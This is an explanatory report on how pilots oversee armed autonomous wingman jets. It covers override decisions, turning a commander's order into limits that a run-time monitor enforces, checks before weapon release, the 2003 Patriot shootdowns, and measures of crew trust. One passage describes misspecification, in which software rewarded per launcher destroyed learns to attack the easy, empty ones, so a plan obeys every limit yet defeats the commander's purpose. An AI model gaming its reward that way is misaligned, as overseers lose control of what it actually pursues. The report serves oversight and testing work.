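An autonomous jet cuts across its patrol area at 450 knots, inside every limit, with the boundary six nautical miles straight ahead. A 2-G turn at that speed has a radius of about 1.7 miles, so the jet must begin turning within 4.3 miles, or about 34 seconds. If an order takes five seconds to arrive and take effect, the pilot has just under half a minute to find out why the jet cut across. If the display shows that the shortcut covers more ground, the pilot can leave the jet alone.

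Answering the last question means weighing benefit against harm, as in a decision to fire. On the easy task, where 29 percent of surprises are faults, overriding is better if allowing a faulty maneuver would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as cancelling a sound one. Pilots won't do this calculation in flight, but planners can do it beforehand for common cases.

| Surprising maneuver | Inside the limits? | Time to ask? | Lost by overriding | Response |
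|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts across the patrol area | Yes | About half a minute | Some radar coverage | Ask, and let it continue meanwhile |
| Turns toward the pilot's own fighter | About to break the minimum distance | No | Almost nothing | Override at once |
| Dives and turns hard, far from other aircraft | Yes | No | Perhaps the jet, if it is dodging a missile | Let it finish, then ask |
| Heads out of the assigned area | About to break a limit | Not before overriding | Perhaps a better position | Override, then ask |

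The procedure works only if the jet and the pilot have the same limits, which planners have to set before takeoff. It also applies only to maneuvers, since target proposals already need the pilot's approval.

Crews would have to practice telling faulty maneuvers from sound but unexpected ones. A simulator session with only staged failures would teach them to cancel everything unexpected. An instructor might instead stage 20 surprising maneuvers, 14 sound and 6 faulty, and count separately how many sound ones the pilot cancels and how many faulty ones the pilot allows.

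## Checking the aircraft's plan against the commander's intent before weapon release

The commander's order sets the limits that help a pilot judge a surprising maneuver, such as the assigned area and the altitude band. It also sets limits on weapons, but these are harder to write because commanders give orders to people, who fill in what the words leave out. A human wingman told to keep a valley quiet until a convoy has passed would also know not to fly low over the road. Software follows only what somebody has written down as a limit or built in through training.

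Planners therefore have to turn the order into limits before the flight, and the pilot has to compare each proposal with both the limits and the order itself. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) describes how the aircrew of a pair of F-35 fighters do this. Before weapon release, they confirm that any changes the software has made to the plan stay within the commander's intent and the briefed parameters.

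### Writing the limits

Suppose a commander gives a fighter pilot one uncrewed jet with two missiles and this order: "A friendly convoy will drive through the valley between 0200 and 0240. Get it through unnoticed and unharmed, then destroy the mobile launchers there before daylight." The table shows how planners might translate the order. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the order | What the commander wants | Limit the software can check |
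|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The convoy gets through, and then the launchers are gone | None |
| Area | The valley, but not the village at its north end | Stay inside a boundary on the map; no impact within 1,000 meters of the village |
| Time window | No attack until the convoy is through, and none in daylight | Hold weapons before 0300 and after 0500 |
| Permitted targets | Mobile missile launchers | The label is "launcher," with a score of at least 90 percent |
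| Rules of engagement (when forces may use weapons) | Certainty about the target, and no harm to civilians | Shape and heat both match; no other moving vehicle within 300 meters; the pilot approves each release |
| Conditions for stopping | No attack on old information | Hold weapons if the link has been silent for 10 seconds |

The software can check the limits on area and time by comparing coordinates and clocks. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) uses the word "automated" for systems of this kind, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data. Checking the limit on target types, however, depends on the software's own label for the target, so a fuel truck that the software mistakes for a launcher passes the check.

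A separate program can enforce the clearly defined limits. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes run time assurance, in which a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks a complex controller's output and changes any command that would break a limit. Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot as the complex controller. On the uncrewed jet, the monitor would turn the aircraft back at the boundary and block a launch at 0259, whatever confidence level the rest of the software reported, but it would not guard against a risk that nobody had written down.

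The table gives no limit for the purpose because the jet cannot sense whether the enemy has noticed the convoy. Planners can only write limits that usually serve the purpose, then look for cases where they don't.

### Obeying the limits and defeating the purpose

In a simulator, the planners can directly measure whether the mission achieved its purpose, since the simulator records whether the enemy saw the trucks and which launchers survived. They might run the mission 1,000 times with different weather, traffic and launcher positions. Runs in which the jet broke a limit are easy to find, but runs in which the mission failed without the jet breaking any limit are more useful.

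| What the jet did | Why the mission failed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Searched low along the road at 0210 | It drew attention to the convoy | Stay high and at least five miles from the road until the convoy is clear |
| Proposed an attack at 0300 with the convoy half an hour late | The explosion alerted the enemy while the trucks were still in the valley | Start when the convoy's leader reports it clear, not at a set time |
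| Proposed the two launchers that were easiest to recognize | Both were empty, and a loaded one drove away | Rank loaded launchers first, and show the pilot how many others it has found |
| Proposed nothing when a launcher aimed at the convoy at 0215 | The launcher hit the convoy | Alert the pilot at once, so that the pilot can ask the commander for permission |

Hobbs and Li use "misspecification" for the gap between the behavior designers wanted and the behavior they described, for instance through training rewards. Software rewarded for each launcher destroyed would learn to attack the easy ones, as in the third row.

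In the fourth row, the aircraft's plan is too cautious. The commander wanted no attack before the convoy was through because an attack would endanger the trucks, but at 0215 holding fire endangered them more. A pilot who knew only the time limit might also have held fire, which is a good reason to brief crews on why each limit exists.

A simulation can reveal only the failures its builders made possible. If convoys run seriously late on 2 percent of missions, 30 random runs have about a 55 percent chance of including no late convoy, and 300 runs have less than a 1 percent chance. But if the simulated convoy always keeps to its schedule, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Planners can improve on random runs by asking someone who knows the valley what usually goes wrong there and simulating those problems.

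Each correction needs a new set of runs because it can cause a new failure. For example, once the jet is set to wait for the convoy leader's report, a lost radio message would keep it waiting until daylight while the launchers left. The planners might then have the pilot call the convoy at 0310 if no report has come. Any later software update also needs new runs. In the UK, the defense ministry's AI rules, JSP 936, require continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their life, according to *Principles into Practice*, a set of cards on the ethics of military AI.

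The crew's briefing should then cover the order in the commander's own words, the reason for each limit, and the failures found in simulation, including any the planners could not fix. The pilot also needs to know which limits the monitor enforces and which the pilot must enforce. An instructor can quickly test the pilot's understanding by asking what they would do if the convoy stopped in the middle of the valley. The pilot understands the order as well as the limits if they ask whether the enemy has seen the trucks instead of just giving a time.

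### The check before release

At 0318, after the convoy's leader has reported the trucks clear, the jet proposes an attack on a parked vehicle labeled "launcher" with a score of 92.

The pilot first has to decide whether the vehicle is what the software has labeled it, by checking the image and the evidence against the label as well as the score. If the image is poor, the pilot can send the jet closer, since a parked launcher usually allows more time to decide than an incoming missile.

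The software should do most of the work of checking whether the attack is within the limits. It can display the time, the distance to the village and the age of the last message, and flag any that fail. The pilot's attention is better spent on the limits that require judgment, such as whether the shape near the vehicle is a person.

The pilot then checks whether anything has changed since the briefing. Suppose the pilot has since heard on the radio that the convoy's leader sent a truck back into the valley to recover a broken-down vehicle. The software still has the earlier "clear" report, so its plan meets every limit. The pilot should refuse or delay the release, because an explosion now could endanger the recovery crew.

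A commander might also let the pilot approve attacks in open country but keep the decision on any target within two miles of the village. This division of authority is harder to maintain when contact is lost. In Visser's F-35 example, jamming cuts the pilots off from headquarters, and they keep the authority to proceed, abort or choose another task. They weigh fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, then continue by a safer route. An uncrewed jet that loses contact with its pilot has nobody aboard to make that judgment, so under the order above it holds its weapons.

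Finally, the pilot needs to know how long the attack can still be stopped. Suppose a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive and the pilot can divert it until 10 seconds before impact. If the link holds, the pilot can still save the people at the target when news arrives in the first 30 seconds. If nobody can recall the missile, the attack can only be stopped before launch. Some weapons also adjust their attack after launch. The cruise missile in Visser's example refines its own approach and aim point, so the crew has to judge before release what it might do later.

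If the pilot can't answer one of these questions, a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, because the jet can propose the same vehicle again a minute later.

### How operators authorized the 2026 missile tests

45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) quotes an executive at Anduril, the manufacturer, describing the YFQ-44A's July 2026 test. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, the company's Lattice software received a target track (the recorded path of a detected object), an operator directed the aircraft to engage, and it fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) adds that the operator was on the ground and that the computer took over again for the release itself.

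This is approval in the strict sense, since the aircraft would not have fired without an order. The requirement for an order is the CCA program's own policy. New Atlas attributes it to a US protocol forbidding autonomous weapon release, but the Pentagon's directive is more permissive.

The YFQ-42A fired its missile in November over the China Lake range in California, also at a digital target (D'Urso, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, 2026). In *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026), Rogoway quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights with inert weapons helped ensure that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. Rogoway does not say who ordered the November shot.

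Both tests address whether a CCA does what its operator orders. That has to come first, because a pilot's refusal has no effect if the jet fires anyway. But the testers had created the target, so the operator did not have to tell a decoy from a real aircraft or worry about a convoy. A test of the rest of the check would include some proposals that the operator should refuse and at least one order to cancel after approval.

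### What a score of 80 leaves out

Many displays condense the evidence for a target into one score, and crews may learn a rule such as "attack above 80." But given the same evidence, the chance that a target is real varies from place to place. Suppose a sensor flags 90 percent of real targets and 10 percent of decoys (dummies built to look like targets). If *b* is the share of tracks that are real, the chance that a flagged track is real is 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

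| Real targets among 100 tracks | Real targets flagged | Decoys flagged | Chance that a flagged track is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

An enemy with 40 launchers and 60 decoys could move the pilot from the first row to the second by putting out 300 more decoys, even though the sensor's performance would not change.

Software that displays a probability has to assume some value of *b*, the share of tracks that are real, usually from its training data or intelligence reports. A score of 80 means odds of 4 to 1 that the track is real. If the software assumed that 40 percent of tracks are real, it started from odds of 2 to 3, so the sensor evidence must have multiplied the odds by six. Where only 10 percent are real, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises them to 6 to 9, so the true chance is 40 percent although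 the pilot's screen shows 80.

A second sensor can fix this. Suppose a heat sensor and a shape sensor each flag 90 percent of real targets and 10 percent of decoys, and their errors are unrelated. Where only one in ten tracks is a real target, a track that passes both sensors has a 90 percent chance of being real. But if every decoy that fools one sensor also fools the other, perhaps because the enemy put a heater inside a realistic dummy, the second sensor adds nothing and the chance stays at 50 percent. A pilot checking a score should therefore ask how many real targets the planners expected in the area, and whether the agreeing sensors could be making the same mistake.

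### What people did when the scores were false

Scielzo and Lin gave participants scores of this kind in the F-16 simulator study described earlier, in which a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Each of the 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four CCAs through four missions of up to 15 minutes, with five tracks in each. In some missions all the scores were accurate, and in others some or all were false, so the display could recommend attacking a decoy. After each decision, participants learned from a message whether the track had been real.

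Participants followed the recommendations less often in the missions with mostly false scores, and they identified fewer tracks correctly. So they noticed that something was wrong, but this was not enough for them to identify the tracks correctly. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants checked a score against the sensor data.

Trust was also higher in missions where the scores were accurate or initially accurate, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.4 in the others. Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission, and the researchers conclude that the first few recommendations had anchored it. If so, a pilot could keep trusting a CCA that was right about its first three targets even after it began to make errors.

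That conclusion is tentative because the paper's mission schedule and results section conflict on which scores were false in two of the four missions. The anchoring result makes sense only if the results section is correct. Each mission also had only five tracks, so participants had little time to change their minds after the switch.

The messages after each decision make the study an easier test than a real mission. A pilot over the valley who attacked a fuel truck might never learn of the mistake, and would have no reason to follow the next recommendation less readily. However, real software is unlikely to be wrong about every track in a mission.

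Both researchers work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that also paid for the study. The company has an interest in the finding that its simulator and trust rating are useful, and the paper recommends the rating to others. It gains less from the other, less surprising finding, that false scores hurt performance.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews have accepted wrong classifications in combat. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot crews sit on the ground, but like a pilot directing a CCA, they had to judge a label on a screen and approve or stop a launch.

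The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The inquiry's findings correspond to the questions a pilot would ask before releasing a weapon.

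| Question | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Was the target what the system had labeled it? | No. The computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. It also failed to answer the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. |
| Was the launch inside the limits? | Yes. The crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defense. |
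| Did the crew know the current situation? | Only partly. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery. |
| Who had authority? | The crew, in self-defense. |
| Could they have waited? | They had about a minute to decide. With a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. |

The battery was there to protect coalition forces, but it killed two of their members even though its crew and software followed the rules. The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat that Iraq actually posed.

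Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this led to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. One fired, and the missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead. The officer thought the launchers would still wait for an order to fire, but in automatic mode they did not. A CCA pilot could make the same error by assuming that the aircraft will wait for approval when it will fire unless vetoed.

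An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, finding that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who later investigated the human causes, considers that judgment hindsight and argues that both crews acted as they had been trained.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Patriot operators had learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question." Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not include this information. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and so has some stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software." The board gave equal weight to other failures, including identification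 equipment that had performed badly in many exercises. Overtrust was one of several causes, and the Tornado would have survived if its transponder had been working.

The case also shows how rare targets affect a real system. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of its engagements hit friendly aircraft.

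The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, first responded by withdrawing the crews' right to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Later, the Army added oversight to the launch decision and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications, though it did not substantially lengthen the training. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system," even if a person has to press the button.

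A pilot directing a CCA against parked vehicles would usually have an easier decision than the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was about to hit them. The pilot's situation is most like the crew's when the CCA is defending the pilot's own fighter.

### Does intent fit into a list?

Some scholars doubt that limits can ever convey a commander's intent. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish trust based only on predictability and reliability, which suits any tool, from a deeper kind, like trust between people, based on understanding what the other party values. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, define the machines at issue as ones that select and attack targets without a person, respond to changes in context and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. The more a machine does this, the less its past behavior predicts what it will do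 next, and the less a record of reliability justifies trusting it.

The same problem affects limits. If refugees start walking along the road behind the convoy, or the launchers' crews begin to surrender, no limit in the order above covers either event, since the only rule about bystanders concerns moving vehicles. A good human wingman would know what the commander wanted without being told. Planners can add limits for refugees and surrender, but the next mission will bring events that those limits don't cover. Visser, from a pilot's perspective, similarly describes intent and the choice of what matters most as human judgments that depend on context.

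The usual reply is to narrow the task rather than add to the list. If the jet may attack only one launcher that the pilot has already identified, in the next ten minutes, with nothing else nearby, few questions of interpretation remain. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues more broadly that unreliability restricts how, when and where such weapons may be used, but that it doesn't support a blanket conclusion about all of them. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a still narrower role for AI, preventing humanitarian errors and attacks on friendly forces. Software that could only block an attack, for example because it recognized a hospital, would not need to understand why the commander had ordered the attack.

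Small tasks avoid most of the problem, but the computer can still mislabel a target. The Patriot battery had the narrow task of shooting down missiles coming at it, and nobody disputed what the commander wanted. It failed because the computer misclassified the Tornado. Limiting a jet to small tasks also reduces what the Air Force hopes to gain, since a jet that attacks only what its pilot has already identified adds little when the pilot is too busy to identify anything.

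The objection is therefore strongest for the broad orders that make CCAs attractive, such as "deal with the launchers in the valley." For those, planners could let the jet interpret the order freely when it searches and moves, where a wrong guess usually wastes time, but have the pilot interpret it when weapons are involved. Similarly, in Visser's example, the mission commander lets Australia's Ghost Bat drones choose their own small maneuvers but keeps control of lethal force and the overall plan.

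### Does the check make crews trust the aircraft?

There is very little evidence that validation against intent raises crews' trust, and apparently no published experiment has tested it. Visser lists it with training and clear displays among the "trust mechanisms" in the hypothetical F-35 example, but offers no measurements. Evidence on military trust in general is also thin, and King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) calls the subject "significantly under-researched" among armed forces.

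Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect an effect. In Scielzo and Lin's study, participants' trust rose and fell with the accuracy of the scores, which they could judge only because a message confirmed or corrected each decision. Simulated runs of the actual mission, scored against its purpose, would give crews similar feedback before they flew. But the messages in the study were about whether a track was real, and a real track can still be the wrong target.

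The Patriot crews show why more trust should not be the goal. They trusted their system heavily, but nobody had checked its criteria against its mission. A proper check would have revealed that the criteria were broad and lowered the crews' trust, at least for tracks that did not answer the identification signal. Similarly, the simulations would teach the pilot to trust the jet to stay inside its boundary over the valley but to doubt its choice of which launcher to attack first.

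An experiment could test this with two groups of pilots using the same software. Both groups would get the order and its limits, and one would also see the simulated failures from validation and the reasons for each limit. Each pilot would then judge 40 proposed strikes. Every target would be a correctly identified launcher within all the limits, but 10 of the strikes would defeat the commander's purpose. If the better-briefed group refused more of those 10 without refusing more of the other 30, the extra information would have made their trust more accurate, even if their trust ratings fell.

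## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

A pilot's trust rating can fall while the pilot's decisions improve, so a squadron can't tell from ratings alone whether trust is calibrated. It also has to measure the system's reliability, which most studies of trust don't do.

### What each measure misses

Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires on trust in machines, according to *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for military testers (Razin and Alexander, 2024). Some measure trait trust, a person's general tendency to trust machines, and people usually fill them in before a task. The Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire, for example, has six statements to rate from 1 to 5. Others measure state trust, a person's trust in a particular system after using it. The widely cited Checklist for Trust between People and Automation has 12 items on a seven-point scale, some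 about trust and some about distrust. The Trust Perception Scale asks for ratings from 0 to 100 on qualities such as dependability and predictability.

A scale with one overall score can show whether a pilot trusts the jet, while one with several parts can help show why, for instance by separating trust in the jet's competence from trust that it will follow the rules. Razin and Alexander recommend short scales for repeated use during a task and longer ones before and after it, because too many questions tire people and make their answers less useful.

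Most published trust scales are based on answers from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience. A US Army laboratory therefore tried to write a scale for weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report data from 114 soldiers who saw or used armed drones and four-legged robots in exercises, simulations and live-fire events. Some questions asked whether soldiers would prefer AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire. In the analysis, one group of questions that were positive about trust counted against it. The researchers concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

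| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire before flight | General tendency to trust machines | Anything about this system |
| Questionnaire after flight | Opinion of the system as a whole | Changes during the mission, differences between functions, and anything the pilot isn't aware of |
| Rating during the mission | Changes in opinion as they happen | The reasons for them; answering also takes attention |
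| Accepting or delegating | Whether the crew used the system | Why; a busy pilot may accept advice without trusting it |
| Overriding | Whether the crew took a task back | Errors that the crew never noticed |
| Response time | How long the crew took to decide | Whether the crew spent that time checking |
| Gaze | Where the pilot looked | Whether the pilot understood what was there |
| Heart rate and other bodily signals | Arousal | What caused it |

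### Seventeen aviators and an imperfect aid

The gaps in questionnaires would matter less if the answers predicted what pilots do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. They did the same four desktop tasks as in the Army handover experiment: warning lights, radio, tracking and fuel.

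Each aviator completed four runs of about five minutes. The software was about 70 percent accurate in two runs and 90 percent accurate in the other two. Aviators could hand over a task whenever they liked, which the researchers call delegation, or when a prompt appeared because their performance had dropped, which the researchers call compliance. Aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire before the runs and the trust checklist after each one.

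Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (*p* = .047), but neither score predicted how long they left the software on (all *p* > .48), whether they delegated a task, or whether they followed a prompt.

The type of task did predict delegation. Aviators delegated the fuel task in 59 of 68 runs and tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. Fuel and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over relieves aviators more. Workload predicted compliance with prompts. Aviators rated their workload at about 21 on average when they followed a prompt and 16 when they did not (*p* < .001).

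The software's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels "good enough" for these tasks, and the aviators may have been right. A person who is 60 percent accurate on a task while doing three others gains by handing it to software that is 70 percent accurate. Ignoring the difference in reliability would be dangerous when approving targets, because software that is 70 percent accurate makes three times as many errors as software that is 90 percent accurate.

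The pilots may also not have noticed the difference between the two versions. If a pilot checked ten actions by each version, the worse one would look at least as good as the better one about one time in five. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, described in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 drone operators a target-spotting aid that was either 90 or 70 percent accurate. The operators had to verify each alert themselves, yet their stated trust did not differ reliably between the two aids. When the researchers took fatigue into account, trust was higher in the more accurate aid, but each subgroup then had only about four people.

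Seventeen aviators are too few to show that stated trust has no effect on use. With one trust score per person, a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 almost half the time. The checklist measured trust in the software as a whole, but the aviators decided task by task whether to use it, so their scores could hardly have predicted that they would hand over the fuel task but keep the radio. The aviators also faced no consequences for a bad choice.

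Two other studies did find a link between reported trust and behavior. In the F-16 simulator study of false target scores, Scielzo and Lin found that trust reported after a mission correlated with following the software's recommendations (*r* = 0.48), accounting for about 23 percent of the variation. In a 2023 search-and-rescue experiment with drones, Hartzler and colleagues found that trusting behavior was more common when people reported high trust during the task. Both teams included staff from CAE USA, the company whose in-mission rating they were testing. These results need not contradict the Army's, because Scielzo and Lin combined missions in which the scores were mostly right with missions in which they were mostly wrong. That change is much larger than one from 90 to 70 percent, and participants could hardly miss it.

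Questionnaires can show that crews have noticed a large change in a system, but they are a poor substitute for a record of use. This weakens several findings described earlier. The F-16 pilots' nearly universal trust in Auto GCAS shows that they thought well of it, but a log of how often they left it switched on would be better evidence of reliance. The airline diversion study is stronger because the researchers also counted how often pilots looked up weather and charts. A study that reports only higher trust ratings for a new display shows that people thought better of the system when they used the display, but they might have relied on the system exactly as before.

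### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program set out to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft. Because pilots can't fill in questionnaires during a dogfight, part of the work was to find ways to measure trust during flight. According to Halldale, the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace supported the program's first phase. Researchers from both tested such measures in the air.

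Highland and colleagues studied nine evaluation pilots in nine live-flight vignettes. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a close dogfight while the pilot monitored it and did a separate mission-management task. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much of their gaze went to checking it, and their workload in real time. They found that all three were potential indicators of trust.

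The researchers left open whether the pilots' trust was appropriate. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may know that it is reliable, may not have noticed that it is unreliable, or may have no time to look. They also validated the new indicators against traditional questionnaires, so the indicators share some of the questionnaires' weaknesses.

Workload also has causes unrelated to trust. In a University of Iowa thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to find which features of a dogfight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, drive the pilot's workload while software flies. If workload rises whenever the opponent is close, an evaluator who ignores distance would mistake that rise for a sign of distrust.

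In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing for aviation regulators, Javorsek (2022) proposed measuring flight hours per disengagement, an idea taken from companies that count miles per disengagement when testing self-driving cars. Javorsek, who then led an Air Force operational test unit, noted that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver, while the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft. Javorsek therefore proposed turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft for autonomy.

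Flight hours per disengagement can rise because pilots are checking the software less closely, even if it has not improved. Suppose software makes eight serious errors in 100 flight hours. Alert pilots catch six and also take over four times unnecessarily, which makes ten disengagements, or one every 10 hours. A year later, the software makes errors at the same rate, but the pilots check it less closely. Over another 100 hours, they catch three errors and take over unnecessarily once. The figure is now 25 hours per disengagement, although the pilots miss five errors instead of two.

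In 2023, AI agents in the Air Combat Evolution program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Officials withheld the AI's win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

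The unused switch is good evidence that the AI flew safely in those fights, but weak evidence of its long-term reliability. With 95 percent confidence, 21 flawless flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent, and the team kept changing the software.

Pilots may also take over from software they trust. In fall 2025, according to the magazine Aerospace America, test pilot students flew the X-62A while AI agents dodged simulated missiles. The crew took back control whenever an agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, so most takeovers may have been planned. Bodily signals would have been just as hard to interpret. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A flight test engineer called one flight "extremely nauseating," and nausea can raise heart rate even in someone who trusts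 the software.

### Scoring decisions against the truth

To classify trust, an evaluator has to know whether the system was right each time the crew relied on it or refused to.

| | Crew accepts | Crew rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Good reliance | Possible undertrust |
| **System wrong** | Possible overtrust | Good rejection |

Only the pattern over many decisions shows whether a pilot's trust matches the system's reliability. A single decision proves little, because a pilot who correctly believes that a recommendation has a 95 percent chance of being right will sometimes accept a wrong one.

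Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. One crew accepts them all. A second checks the evidence, accepts 76 of the correct ones, and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. A third accepts 82 at random, so its row in the table shows the average result.

| Crew | Correct ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Right decisions | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
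| Checks the evidence | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Accepts 82 at random | 65.6 | 3.6 | 69.2 | 82 |

The crew that checks makes ten more right decisions than the crew that accepts everything, although it relies on the software less. It also accepts exactly as many recommendations as the random crew, so the best and worst crews have the same acceptance rate.

A better score is the share of correct recommendations the crew accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. For the crew that checks, this is 95 − 30, or 65 points. For the other two crews it is zero, because they accept wrong recommendations as readily as correct ones.

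Counting right decisions also has a weakness, because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the software were correct 98 times in 100, the crew that accepts everything would make 98 right decisions. The crew that checks, with the same habits as before, would make about 94 or 95, because it would reject about five good recommendations to catch one or two bad ones. But if approving a wrong target does nine times as much harm as refusing a correct one, accepting everything causes 18 units of harm and checking causes about 10. The evaluator therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before ranking the crews.

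The same table could classify the dogfight data. Reviewers would go through the recordings and judge, for each part of the fight, whether the pilot should have taken over, then compare that with whether the pilot did. This is slow, and reviewers will sometimes disagree, but without it, disengagements and gaze show only how the pilot behaved.

The table has no cell for a target the software never proposed, such as a launcher on a side road the jet skipped, so an evaluator has to score omissions separately.

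### Should a program test the system or the crew?

Some analysts think programs pay too much attention to whether crews feel trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) argues that developers cannot build trust into a machine because different people need different evidence to trust it. Tate argues that programs should instead establish whether a system is trustworthy, meaning that it dependably does its job and avoids doing harm, and works with people who will dependably use it correctly.

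Tate recommends an assurance case, which is a set of explicit claims with the arguments and evidence for each. One claim might be that the jet cannot launch a weapon outside its assigned area. The argument would be that a separate monitor blocks such launches, and the evidence would be test runs in which the software commanded such launches and none occurred.

Commercial incentives strengthen this argument. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors benefit from as much trust as possible, whether or not the product deserves it. They also use the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example. Before the war, testers had tried the system against aircraft in a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many coalition sorties in the war had features that were missing from those tests. A questionnaire would probably have shown that Patriot operators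 trusted their system, and a program that measured only trust would have counted that as a success.

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defense official, replies that technical assurance can produce equipment that nobody uses, and describes radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Plummer proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use. Tate partly agrees, since a system is useless if its operators ignore it or switch it off, as F-16 pilots did with their early ground warning systems.

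The two sides are closer than they sound. Plummer would have operators ask whether a system works when communications are poor, reduces mental load, fits in with other equipment and fails gracefully. These are mostly questions about the system, which an evaluator could answer without asking how anyone feels. Tate's definition of a trustworthy system includes correct use by its crew, so a test without the crew would be incomplete.

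Plummer treats adoption as the measure of operators' trust, but high adoption can be misleading. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a crew that accepts them all has the highest adoption rate but approves all 20 errors. Low adoption is more useful as a warning. If crews reject a system that has tested well, evaluators should find out whether the crews have seen a fault that the tests missed. Giving crews a planted mix of correct and incorrect recommendations would show whether they have a good reason to reject the system or are relying only on its bad reputation.

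### Before clearing a crew

Clearing a crew means allowing it to use a function on operations, such as acting on a jet's target proposals. The evaluator should count a proposal as correct only if the target is real and the attack is within the limits and serves the commander's purpose. The pass marks in the table are invented, and someone with authority would have to set the real ones.

| What to record | Why | Invented pass mark |
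|---|---|---|
| The software version, and its accuracy in each set of conditions | Trust has nothing to match without it | The system meets its own standard, or the test stops |
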